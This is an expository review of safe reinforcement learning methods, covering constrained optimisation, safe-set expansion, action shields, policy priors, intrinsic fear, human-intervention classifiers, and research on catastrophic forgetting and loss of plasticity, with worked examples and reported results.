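SAC-Lagrangian finished above its own limit on average cost in all three tasks, after 5 million training steps in the two robot tasks and 3 million in CityLearn. Limiting the tail reduced violations in the robot tasks by about three-quarters. It lowered reward by less than 10% in PointGoal1 but by 23% to 31% in PointButton1, where both tail-limited methods still ended slightly over the limit. When the limit in PointButton1 applied to the worst half of episodes instead of the worst quarter, ORAC met it with a tail cost of 9.6, but WCSAC exceeded it with 11.9.

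The table gives only weak evidence that optimism helps in larger tasks. ORAC earns 0.7 and 1.1 points more reward than WCSAC in the two robot tasks, but the standard deviations between runs range from 1.3 to 3.7. In CityLearn the gain is 118 points, about one standard deviation of WCSAC's results. All these figures describe policies after training, and McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safety during training.

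### Safe sets that grow outward

An agent can stay within a limit from the first episode only if it has some knowledge before it acts. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts from a small set of options that the designer knows to be safe, such as a few settings of a machine. It then adds options that its measurements show to be safe with high probability. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, explain that SafeOpt can jump straight to any option it has certified, but a robot has to travel to each new place. SafeOpt's successors for reinforcement learning therefore also check that the robot can safely reach each new place and return, so that it doesn't get trapped.

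The version by Murali and colleagues certifies a place s if it is close enough to a certified place s′:

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lower end of a confidence interval for the safety of s′, L is the maximum rate at which safety can change with distance, and h is the lowest acceptable value. Suppose a rover's measurements put the safety of its current position between 0.3 and 0.5, and h is 0. If safety changes by at most 0.1 per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover goes to the place at the edge of the safe set where its safety estimate is most uncertain, takes another measurement, and repeats. When the remaining uncertainty is small enough, it starts collecting reward inside the set.

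This method needs a safe starting area, a value for L, a bound on measurement noise and a map of where each move leads. If safety in the example can actually change by 0.2 per metre, the ground might become dangerous after 1.5 metres, but the rule would still certify 3 metres as safe. If L is instead set too high, at 0.6 per metre, and places are 1 metre apart, even a noise-free measurement of 0.5 would certify only 0.83 metres, so the rover could never leave its starting area.

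Even with a correct L, an agent that moves only through certified places may not reach all the safe terrain, because it cannot cross a dangerous strip between two safe regions. Vignola and colleagues describe the same problem for sets of safe policies, and their guarantee of near-optimal reward covers only the region connected to the starting policies.

Most earlier methods of this kind use Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with its uncertainty but become slow as measurements accumulate. Murali and colleagues' method, CoLSafe-MDP, uses a local weighted average instead. They compared it with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method, in a simulation based on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain. They classed cells with slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe, which was one-sixth of the grid.

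Murali and colleagues report no violations for CoLSafe-MDP and one for SNO-MDP, which occurred while it was expanding its safe set. The final policies had an average reward of 0.981 for CoLSafe-MDP and 0.567 for SNO-MDP. In a smaller artificial grid, neither method had any violations. SNO-MDP's violation shows that an algorithm designed with safety guarantees can still enter unsafe ground, but a single violation on one map does not establish that CoLSafe-MDP is safer. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP, nearly three times as many as for SNO-MDP. However, a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so this figure can't be a count of distinct cells.

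### Shields that replace actions

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that are forbidden. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with introducing shielding to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues built shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as never entering an area before a signal has turned green. On the cliff grid, a shield that replaced every step into the cliff would prevent all falls, even if the agent still chose 10% of its actions at random.

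In most real settings, a shield has to check more than one step ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so the shield must start braking at that distance from an obstacle. If it waits until the next action would cause a collision, no safe action is left.

The designer therefore needs a model of what the dangerous actions lead to, accurate sensors, and a safe replacement for each forbidden action. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a shield built for a dry road will let the car hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. A larger safety margin reduces this risk but also blocks useful actions on dry roads. McCarthy and colleagues criticise shields and similar methods for relying on demanding assumptions and tending to make exploration too conservative.

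Replacing the agent's actions also changes what it learns. If the shield prevents every fall and the agent receives no penalty for its proposals, nothing in training discourages it from proposing steps into the cliff. The finished policy may then be safe only with the shield in place. This matters more if a teacher will eventually remove the shield than if the shield is permanent.

### A trusted policy in reserve

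An agent can also fall back on a complete policy that already behaves safely, even if it performs poorly. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this a policy prior, which may come from training in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act until the estimated risk is too high, then hands control to the prior.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and the prior controls everything after that. The action goes ahead only if

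cost so far + γᵗ Q_pess(s, a) < d

To calculate Q_pess, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost of each future step. In practice, it measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several learned models of the environment differ. Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and there is no discounting. If the predicted future cost is 3 and the uncertainty penalties add 2, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. In a less familiar place, the penalties might add 5, bringing the total to 12, so the prior takes over. As the agent gathers data, the penalties shrink and the agent can go further before the prior takes over.

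The new policy trains inside the learned models, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends where the prior would take over in reality, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more within the limit. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high in a race-car task and in the cartpole task, where the agent swings up a pole on a moving cart.

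Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the prior is safe in every environment the designer considers plausible, and that the real environment is one of them. It also assumes smooth dynamics, with known bounds, and a particular form of random noise. If the designer trained the prior in a simulator whose tires grip better than the real ones, and underestimated the difference, the cost estimates may be too low. The prior would then take over too late and may crash the car.

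Vignola and colleagues compared their method with a version that ignores uncertainty. The full method draws several plausible models and accepts a new policy only if it stays within a tightened limit in all of them. The other version, which checked only the average model, broke the limit in two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cartpole, while the full method stayed within it. On a real remote-controlled race car, checking only the average estimate also led to higher costs during training.

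Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior was trained on. It kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five. It also stayed within the limit when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, a case the proof does not cover. They attribute this to the priors being conservative enough to absorb the difference.

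The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires. The algorithm chose a new action 60 times per second. Over five runs, the reward rose to about twice the prior's, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In another experiment, the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

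A better prior can speed up learning as well as prevent damage. In a navigation task with an unusually small goal, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method whose fallback only braked the robot. Braking kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with a prior that could already reach a larger goal. Two versions that learned the new policy from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes.

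Wendl and colleagues report average costs for these experiments, not the number of individual violations. The cost of hitting a tire rose with the race car's speed, so the limit discouraged hard crashes more than light contact. But as with the guard in the maze, the average can stay within the limit while a few episodes go far beyond it. The guarantee for SOOPER therefore does not rule out an occasional hard crash, and Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

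## Why agents forget dangers they have learned to avoid

Most of the methods in the previous section depend on a learned estimate of what is dangerous. A neural network that makes this estimate can forget a danger once the agent has learned to avoid it, because the agent stops producing examples of that danger for the network to train on.

### The cycle of avoidance and forgetting

Agents that use a neural network can forget dangers in a way that agents with a table of Q-values don't, because the network's weights are shared between situations. On the cliff grid, a network-based agent falls often at first, and training lowers the value of the fatal step. The agent then keeps away from the edge, so its new data contain only safe moves. Each update on those moves shifts the shared weights slightly, and no new falls correct the resulting errors. Eventually the fatal step looks acceptable again,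 so the agent takes it, falls, learns to keep away, and the cycle repeats.

A replay buffer slows this forgetting. Suppose a buffer holds a million transitions, one of which is a catastrophe, and the agent trains on random batches of 32. The catastrophe turns up about once in 31,250 updates, and the network trains on about a million other examples in between. If the agent stores one transition and makes one update per step, it trains on the catastrophe about 32 times before newer data push it out of the buffer, leaving the agent with no examples of it.

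An agent that keeps all its data has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. If the agent has 100 catastrophes early on and none later, a batch of 32 includes one about every 3,000 updates once it has stored 10 million transitions, and about every 31,000 updates at 100 million. A larger penalty gives each example more weight, but it has no effect once the agent has stopped training on those examples.

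Experiments with parking skills show that a replay buffer can delay forgetting. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to park a simulated car in four types of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, and its success at the first type dropped sharply as soon as the second began. Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy method with a buffer of a million transitions, kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million. The skill then began to fade, although half of the transitions from the first task remained and made up a quarter of the buffer.

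The networks had room for all four skills: when Nolle and colleagues mixed the tasks at random, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that its Q-learning agents forgot a lot, and erratically, with small buffers, but that they forgot least and performed best with intermediate buffers rather than the largest ones.

In the parking experiment, the researchers removed the old task, whereas an agent that avoids a danger removes the examples of that danger through its own behaviour. It also usually has far fewer examples to begin with.

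### Adventure Seeker and the fear model

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues designed a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the cycle (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2018, first released in 2016). A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position s between 0 and 1. Each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward of s. If s goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off and the episode ends.

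A good player climbs to a safe distance from the edge and steps back whenever it drifts too close. Staying at around 0.9 earns it about 900 points per 1,000 turns. A player that starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 turns, with about 38 points.

The researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the type of agent that learned the Atari games. It soon learned to avoid falling, but with further training it ended up always moving right. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so when falls are scarce in the training data, nearly all of it favors moving to higher ground. The same kind of agent also failed to master Cart-Pole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. It continued to fail at a constant rate.

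Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called intrinsic fear. It adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so a batch of 32 always includes 16 danger states, however long ago the last catastrophe happened. Because catastrophes become rare, the danger buffer can keep all the danger states.

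The fear model changes the target towards which the Q-network adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a):

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

The first two terms are the usual Q-learning target, which the researchers write without a discount factor. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and increases from zero to its full value early in training. On the hill, λ was 40, although no turn earns more than 1 point. If the fear model puts the chance of a fall from a position near the edge at 60%, moving there brings a penalty of 24, which cancels the reward from at least 24 turns.

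The Q-network can still drift. But if the agent moves back towards the edge, the penalty appears several steps before the fall, so the agent can relearn the danger from a near miss. This works only if the fear radius leaves enough time to turn back. A radius of 5 steps was enough on the hill. In Cart-Pole, some runs with a short radius went well for millions of steps, while others had many failures. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20.

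### How much reward fear can cost

An agent that avoids danger states may also miss out on reward. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the best policy for the original task is in a danger state. Then the best policy under the fear penalty earns almost as much in the original task:

loss in average reward per step ≤ λε

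The proof first applies the fear penalty to the original best policy, which loses at most λ whenever it is in a danger state, or λε on average. The best policy under the penalty must do at least as well after its own penalties are subtracted. Its reward before penalties is no lower, so it falls short of the original best by at most λε.

In the Atari experiments λ was 0.5, so if the best policy is in danger states 1% of the time, the loss is at most 0.005 points per step. If λ were 40, the loss could be as high as 0.4 points per step, out of a maximum of 1. At that λ, if the best policy is in danger states more than 2.5% of the time, the bound exceeds the maximum and no longer guarantees anything.

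The bound is therefore weak when the best rewards lie close to the danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave but cuts the customer if it shaves slightly too close. Even a perfect barber would spend much of its time a few steps away from a cut, so ε would be high. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the resulting loss shrinks as the model is trained on more data. Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes during training, and the fear model has to be trained on some catastrophes before it can predict any.

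### What intrinsic fear achieved

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling. Agents with intrinsic fear also did far better in Cart-Pole. The researchers then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it learned to score within a few thousand episodes, while the ordinary DQN earned nothing. Because the ordinary agent never learned to cross, the Freeway result shows that fear can speed up learning but not that it prevents forgetting.

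In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, intrinsic fear raised the reward, but the agent had about as many catastrophes as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted lost lives in exchange for more points. Enough reward can outweigh the fear penalty, just as it can outweigh the penalty for a fall on the cliff grid, so an agent that remembers a danger may still not avoid it.

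The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, replaying catastrophes more often than other experience, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. If dilution were the only problem, extra replay should have helped. It may have failed because a replayed fall corrects only the value of the final step. The values of earlier steps depend on bootstrapping from one state to the next, and examples of those steps have also become scarce. The fear model learns directly that the whole approach is dangerous, which fits the researchers' view that the danger zone is essential. Some of the collapse may also have come from the general instability of Q-learning with a neural network. The paper gives few details of the replay test, and a different form of replay might still work.

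### A human who blocks catastrophic actions

Intrinsic fear reduces repeated catastrophes, but the agent still has to experience the first ones. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent those too. In their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a person watches every step and can replace an action with a safe one before it takes effect. The agent then receives a penalty for the action it proposed.

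The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A classifier learns to imitate the person's decisions, then permanently takes over the blocking. It is a kind of shield, but it learns from examples instead of following rules that a designer has written. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though it would also block some harmless actions.

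They tested HIRL on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. All can be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. A person watched for about 4.5 hours while the game ran at reduced speed, and the classifier then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

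Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The classifier was less reliable in Road Runner, where it reduced catastrophes but did not prevent them all.

The researchers also trained agents with a person who blocked catastrophic actions at first. After the blocking stopped, the agents only received penalties for these actions. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best total score, so no later reward could make a catastrophe worthwhile. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

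### Testing for forgetting in Pong

The remaining catastrophes could be due to chance, since the agent chooses its actions partly at random, or the agent may have forgotten the danger. To separate these explanations, Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness, the learning, or both in a trained HIRL agent. They then counted the catastrophes it attempted per episode, all of which the classifier blocked.

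| How the agent chooses actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its own probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning off, the agent attempted a catastrophe about a quarter as often. When it also stopped choosing at random, it attempted none. With learning on and only the randomness removed, attempts rose to about one every 13 episodes. This increase may have occurred because an agent without randomness always takes the most likely action, even when drift has temporarily made that action a dangerous one.

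The evidence for forgetting is stronger in the bottom row. In the top row, the standard errors are 0.004 and 0.001, so the difference is only a little more than twice its standard error. In the bottom row, the rate with learning on is more than four times its standard error, and the researchers saw no attempts with learning off.

After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Turning learning off can therefore preserve a bad policy. If engineers happened to stop training when the probability was 0.3, the agent would keep repeating the mistake.

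The Pong agent used A3C, an on-policy method without a replay buffer, so the cycle doesn't depend on old examples leaving a buffer. The agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames and updated its policy every 20 steps, so roughly 5,000 updates passed between attempts. In HIRL these attempts do no damage because the classifier blocks the action, but the agent still receives the penalty, which reminds it of the danger. The classifier has finished training, so the agent's later updates can't make the classifier forget.

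The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to agents with different designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Developers who train many agents on one task can therefore reuse the human's work for all of them.

### The cost of human oversight

That cost can still be very high. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

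C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is about 16,000 seconds, or a little over 4 hours.

ρ was low because the agent was untrained and attempted catastrophes all the time. Once it had learned to avoid them, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. An agent that is better at avoiding a danger produces examples of it less often, so if the researchers had started with an agent this careful, they would have needed about 110 days of continuous watching to collect the same 120 examples.

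Some dangers are rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents of the time could need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges they might fall from. A person needs at least about a tenth of a second to respond to each frame, so watching them all would take 116 days without a break, or nearly a year of eight-hour days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to such games. They suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or letting the person rest until the agent gets close to a danger.

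*Look Before You Leap* (2021) later used the first of these ideas, training a similar classifier on simulated robot tasks with obstacles. The paper hid the penalties so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacles too quickly, and sometimes started the agent right next to one. At a tenth of a second per label, two of the tasks needed about 3 hours of human work and the third about 5. Starting a simulated robot beside an obstacle is harmless, but the person would have to stop a real robot every time before it hit the obstacle.

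Another approach is to start with an agent that reaches fewer catastrophic states. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes an agent that first learned a model of its environment and then used it to plan. In two small grid worlds, it reached 49 and 100 catastrophic states even without a classifier to block it, compared with 162 and 188 for an agent without a model. By the formula above, though, such an agent also takes longer to supply the examples a classifier needs.

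### Later evidence

The results on intrinsic fear and HIRL come from small agents in simple games. The networks used on the hill and in Cart-Pole, for instance, had a single hidden layer of 128 units. Neither study appears to have been directly replicated on current systems or on language models, so it is unknown how often a large modern agent would go through the same cycle.

Peng and Billard (2024) made the closest later observation in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, a study of methods for teaching robots which areas are forbidden. These methods infer the areas by comparing safe demonstrations with the routes of an agent that seeks more reward. In one run of an older method, the network had identified most of a forbidden area by round 18. The agent then avoided that area and moved much as the demonstrator did, so the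 new data contained little evidence of the boundary. By round 26, the network no longer classified part of the area as forbidden, and by round 30 the agent was entering it again.

Peng and Billard call this constraint forgetting. To counter it, they save the states that the network rates as most likely to be forbidden in each round, and keep training on them. Over five runs in each of three simulated tasks, this made the learned boundaries more accurate, especially around an irregular obstacle, but it made little difference when the only boundary was a straight wall. Replay may have helped here, unlike in Lipton and colleagues' test, because this network classifies states directly as allowed or forbidden, without having to propagate information about danger back through a chain of Q-values.

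In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO in a simulated street scene. They gave a network 38 short examples of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of safe movement, then penalized the agent when its recent movements resembled the dangerous ones. Episodes lasted an average of 108 to 135 steps out of a possible 150, depending on how close the resemblance had to be, compared with 115 for plain PPO, but the agents hardly ever reached the goal. An earlier version that reacted to single images imposed a small penalty all the time, which made ending the episode early the better choice, and episodes lasted only 61 steps on average. The study did not test whether agents forget a danger they have learned to avoid.

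A change of task can also bring back unsafe behaviour. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method for constrained MDPs, to train a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks beside a coffee mug that it must not tip over. Violations rose sharply when the task changed from turning a faucet to pressing a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. This rise may just reflect unfamiliar movements. Violations rose again when the button task returned later, which is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already been trained on that task.

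Safe EWC, which penalises violations and resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, avoided these rises. But it succeeded at only 14% of the tasks, against 85% for CPO, and an arm that rarely completes its task may have fewer chances to knock over the mug. Preserving what the network had learned about its tasks was not enough to keep the arm safe. When Coursey and colleagues protected the weights without penalising violations, the average total cost was about five times as high as with Safe EWC, though costs varied widely between runs and tasks.

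## Keeping old skills and staying able to learn

When an agent learns a series of tasks, freely changing the weights that earlier tasks use makes it forget those tasks, but barely changing them keeps it from learning the new one. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma, where plasticity is a network's remaining ability to learn from new data. The dilemma may partly explain why the robot arm trained with Safe EWC completed so few tasks.

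An agent can lose plasticity even when nothing protects its old skills, because long training can leave its network slow to learn. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from forgetting and mentions a third problem, the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when the task changes and recovers later. A test at the end of training would miss this drop, but a robot could do damage while it lasts.

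### Protecting old skills

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to keep practising the old tasks. An off-policy agent can reserve part of its replay buffer for data from them, as Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) did in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. In one of their robot experiments, 10,000 old transitions permanently filled a tenth of the buffer.

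CLEAR, which Rolnick and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds imitation of past behaviour. The agent stores the action probabilities it had at the time along with each experience. It then trains on a mixture of new and stored experience, with a penalty for departing from the stored probabilities:

penalty = average over stored states of KL(π_old ‖ π)

If the old policy braked in some situation with probability 0.9 and the current one brakes with probability 0.5, the penalty for that situation is 0.53 bits. If the current probability is 0.01, the penalty is 5.5 bits. The agent has to keep old data and use part of every update to train on them. The imitation term also preserves old mistakes along with old skills.

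Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old data during later training. After the agent has learned a task, EWC records the value θᵢ* of each weight and estimates its importance Fᵢ. While the agent learns the next task, the method adds

penalty = λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of the weight and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to that weight. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the agent's choices.

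Suppose a weight has an old value of 0 and the new task's loss is (θ − 1)², which alone would move the weight to 1. With the penalty, the total loss is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λF). A weight with λF = 0.01 moves 99% of the way to 1, while one with λF = 9 moves only 10%. Penalties from successive tasks add up. If ten earlier tasks each contribute 1 to λF and share the old value of 0, the weight moves only 9% of the way, so a long series of tasks can leave the network with little room to learn.

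EWC takes little computation, but it stores an old value and an importance for every weight. The importance estimates are reliable only for small changes. The penalty can also block harmless changes, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Imitation, by contrast, allows any change that leaves the old choices intact. EWC is also hard to tune. Wołczyk and colleagues used a penalty strength (λ) of 100 for robot tasks and 2 million for the game NetHack.

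A designer can also use two networks. In Progress & Compress, a 2018 method, one network learns the new task, then a second network, which holds all the earlier skills, learns to imitate the first through a process called distillation. The first network can change freely, but the second still needs protection against forgetting while it learns, so Progress & Compress uses a form of EWC. The method also requires an extra round of training after each task and a signal that the task has ended.

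Separate modules avoid the conflict by giving each task its own weights. Progressive networks add a new set of weights for every task and freeze the old ones, while PackNet freezes part of an existing network after each task. Freezing weights prevents forgetting, but progressive networks grow with every task and PackNet eventually runs out of free weights. As Wołczyk and colleagues point out, most of these methods also need a label for the agent's current task, and few realistic problems divide into clearly separate tasks.

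### How exploration erases skills

An agent can forget useful skills even if its task never changes. It can reach some situations only by passing through others, so early in training it practises the nearby ones but not the distant ones. The resulting updates change the shared weights, and by the time the agent reaches the distant situations, it may no longer know what to do there.

Wołczyk and colleagues studied forgetting in agents that already had some skill when reinforcement learning began, and identified two ways it happens. An agent may know only the later part of a task, and forget it while spending a long time learning the beginning. Or an agent may copy an expert slightly imperfectly, and its small errors add up so that it rarely reaches the later part and forgets how to do it. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake that ends the run, about 37% of runs last 1,000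 steps but fewer than 1% last 5,000.

NetHack, a dungeon game with a new layout in every run, is an example of the second case. The starting model had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored 5,218 points on average but rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend often went much deeper. The researchers then trained it further with a version of PPO, with and without methods for retaining skills.

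| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with imitation on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Fine-tuning alone reduced the model's score by 88%, leaving it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. EWC prevented much of this loss, but the model still ended below its starting score. Kickstarting doubled the starting score. Like imitation on stored states, it penalises the KL divergence from the original policy, but it calculates the penalty in the states the agent is currently visiting rather than in states from recorded games.

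For the same reason, kickstarting can fail to preserve skills that the agent doesn't currently use. NetHack has a branch of puzzle levels called Sokoban, which brings no immediate reward but provides valuable equipment. The agent didn't reach these levels early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting had difficulty preserving the skill of solving them. Imitation on AutoAscend's games kept training the agent on them, so it preserved this skill better, although kickstarting had the highest score.

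In the NetHack comparison, the researchers switched off the entropy bonus in the runs with retention methods, so part of the gain could come from less random play rather than retention. Their other experiments give more direct evidence of forgetting.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to play from the seventh room onward and then had to start from the first. It did not reach the seventh room for about 20 million steps, and its success rate fell considerably when researchers placed it there for testing. The rate rose once the agent began visiting the room again, but never returned to its original level. With imitation or EWC, the success rate stayed close to the original level throughout.

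The clearest test used a simulated robot arm that had to complete four jobs in order. At the start, it always succeeded at the last two, removing a peg and pushing an object around a wall. While it learned the first two jobs, its success at the wall task fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and it ended up doing no better than an arm trained from scratch. With imitation as a retention method, it completed the whole sequence 80% of the time. When the researchers moved the familiar jobs to the beginning, the arm practised them from the start and did not forget them, even without a retention method.

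They also varied the number of unfamiliar jobs that came first. Their measure of transfer is 0 if prior skill doesn't speed up learning and 1 if the arm succeeds from the start. With one unfamiliar job first, transfer on the wall task was 0.18 (with a wide margin of error) for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.88 for EWC and 0.93 for imitation. With four, the values were 0, 0.62 and 0.97. Imitation still worked reasonably well with only 100 stored examples, though the arm lost more of its skill at first.

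Wołczyk and colleagues tried networks with two to four layers and 256 to 1,024 units per layer, and found no clear relation between size and forgetting. EWC tended to fail in the two-layer networks, and the researchers suspect its penalty left those networks too little plasticity. None of their models had more than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current language models, which are much larger.

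### Why networks stop learning

Some of the lost plasticity comes from inactive units. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If updates make the total negative in every situation the agent meets, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so training no longer changes the weights that feed it. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) credit Sokar and colleagues (2023) with identifying these dormant units in reinforcement learning and developing a method to detect and recycle them.

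Agents can also rely too heavily on their earliest experience, a tendency Nikishin and colleagues (2022) called the primacy bias. Uniform sampling from a replay buffer contributes to this. Suppose an agent trains for a million steps, keeps all its data and draws a batch of 32 transitions at each step. It uses a transition from step 1,000 about 220 times, but one from step 500,000 only about 22 times. The early transitions come from a poor policy, and the network may fit them so closely that it has trouble learning from better data.

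Hussing and colleagues (2024) offered another explanation. Early in training, the agent has tried few actions, so bootstrapping can make its value estimates diverge, and the network then has to recover from very large errors. If they are right, more varied early data or more stable value estimates would help even if the agent reused old experience just as often.

A reset is the most drastic way to restore plasticity. The designer replaces the network's weights with new random ones but keeps the replay buffer, so the new network can immediately start learning from all the stored experience. The agent loses its skill until it has relearned, which is acceptable in a simulator. On a real robot, the new network would act almost at random at first and could repeat accidents that the old one had learned to avoid. On-policy agents such as those trained with PPO have no buffer to relearn from, so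 they lose even more in a full reset.

### Noise in the policy and in the environment

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that too little randomness in an agent's actions can make a network hard to train, and that randomness in the environment can either damage plasticity or help preserve it.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that control movements. For each movement, the network outputs an average μ, and the agent samples its action from a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ. Training often makes σ shrink, much as a language model's entropy collapses.

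In a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a small σ makes each update larger. The gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², and a sampled action is typically about one σ from μ, so the gradient's size is about 1/σ. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the average gradient grows at least this fast as σ shrinks, and the sharpest curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become ten times larger and the curvature 100 times larger, so previously safe steps can overshoot. In tests on a simulated robot arm in which the researchers periodically reset σ, their measurements roughly followed these rates.

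They then ran 100 training runs per method in Slippery Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot must adapt to new friction every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed as σ shrank. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off at slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for better methods. One of those methods combines adjusted optimizer settings with a penalty on large weights. Standard PPO did equally well when it followed the σ values recorded with that method.

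Continual Backpropagation, which reinitialises little-used units, earned about 20% less than these two methods once the researchers switched off all randomness in the final policies. Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why established remedies work. The matched run supports this for one remedy on one benchmark, but the researchers did not run the same test for Continual Backpropagation.

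In their other experiment, the researchers trained a simulated Franka robot arm to reach targets, then locked its first joint. Resetting σ to 1 let the arm adapt within 100 training iterations. It did much better than arms whose σ was not reset, even those with an entropy bonus of 0.01. Resetting σ changes only how random the actions are and keeps the learned movements, so it discards less than a full reset.

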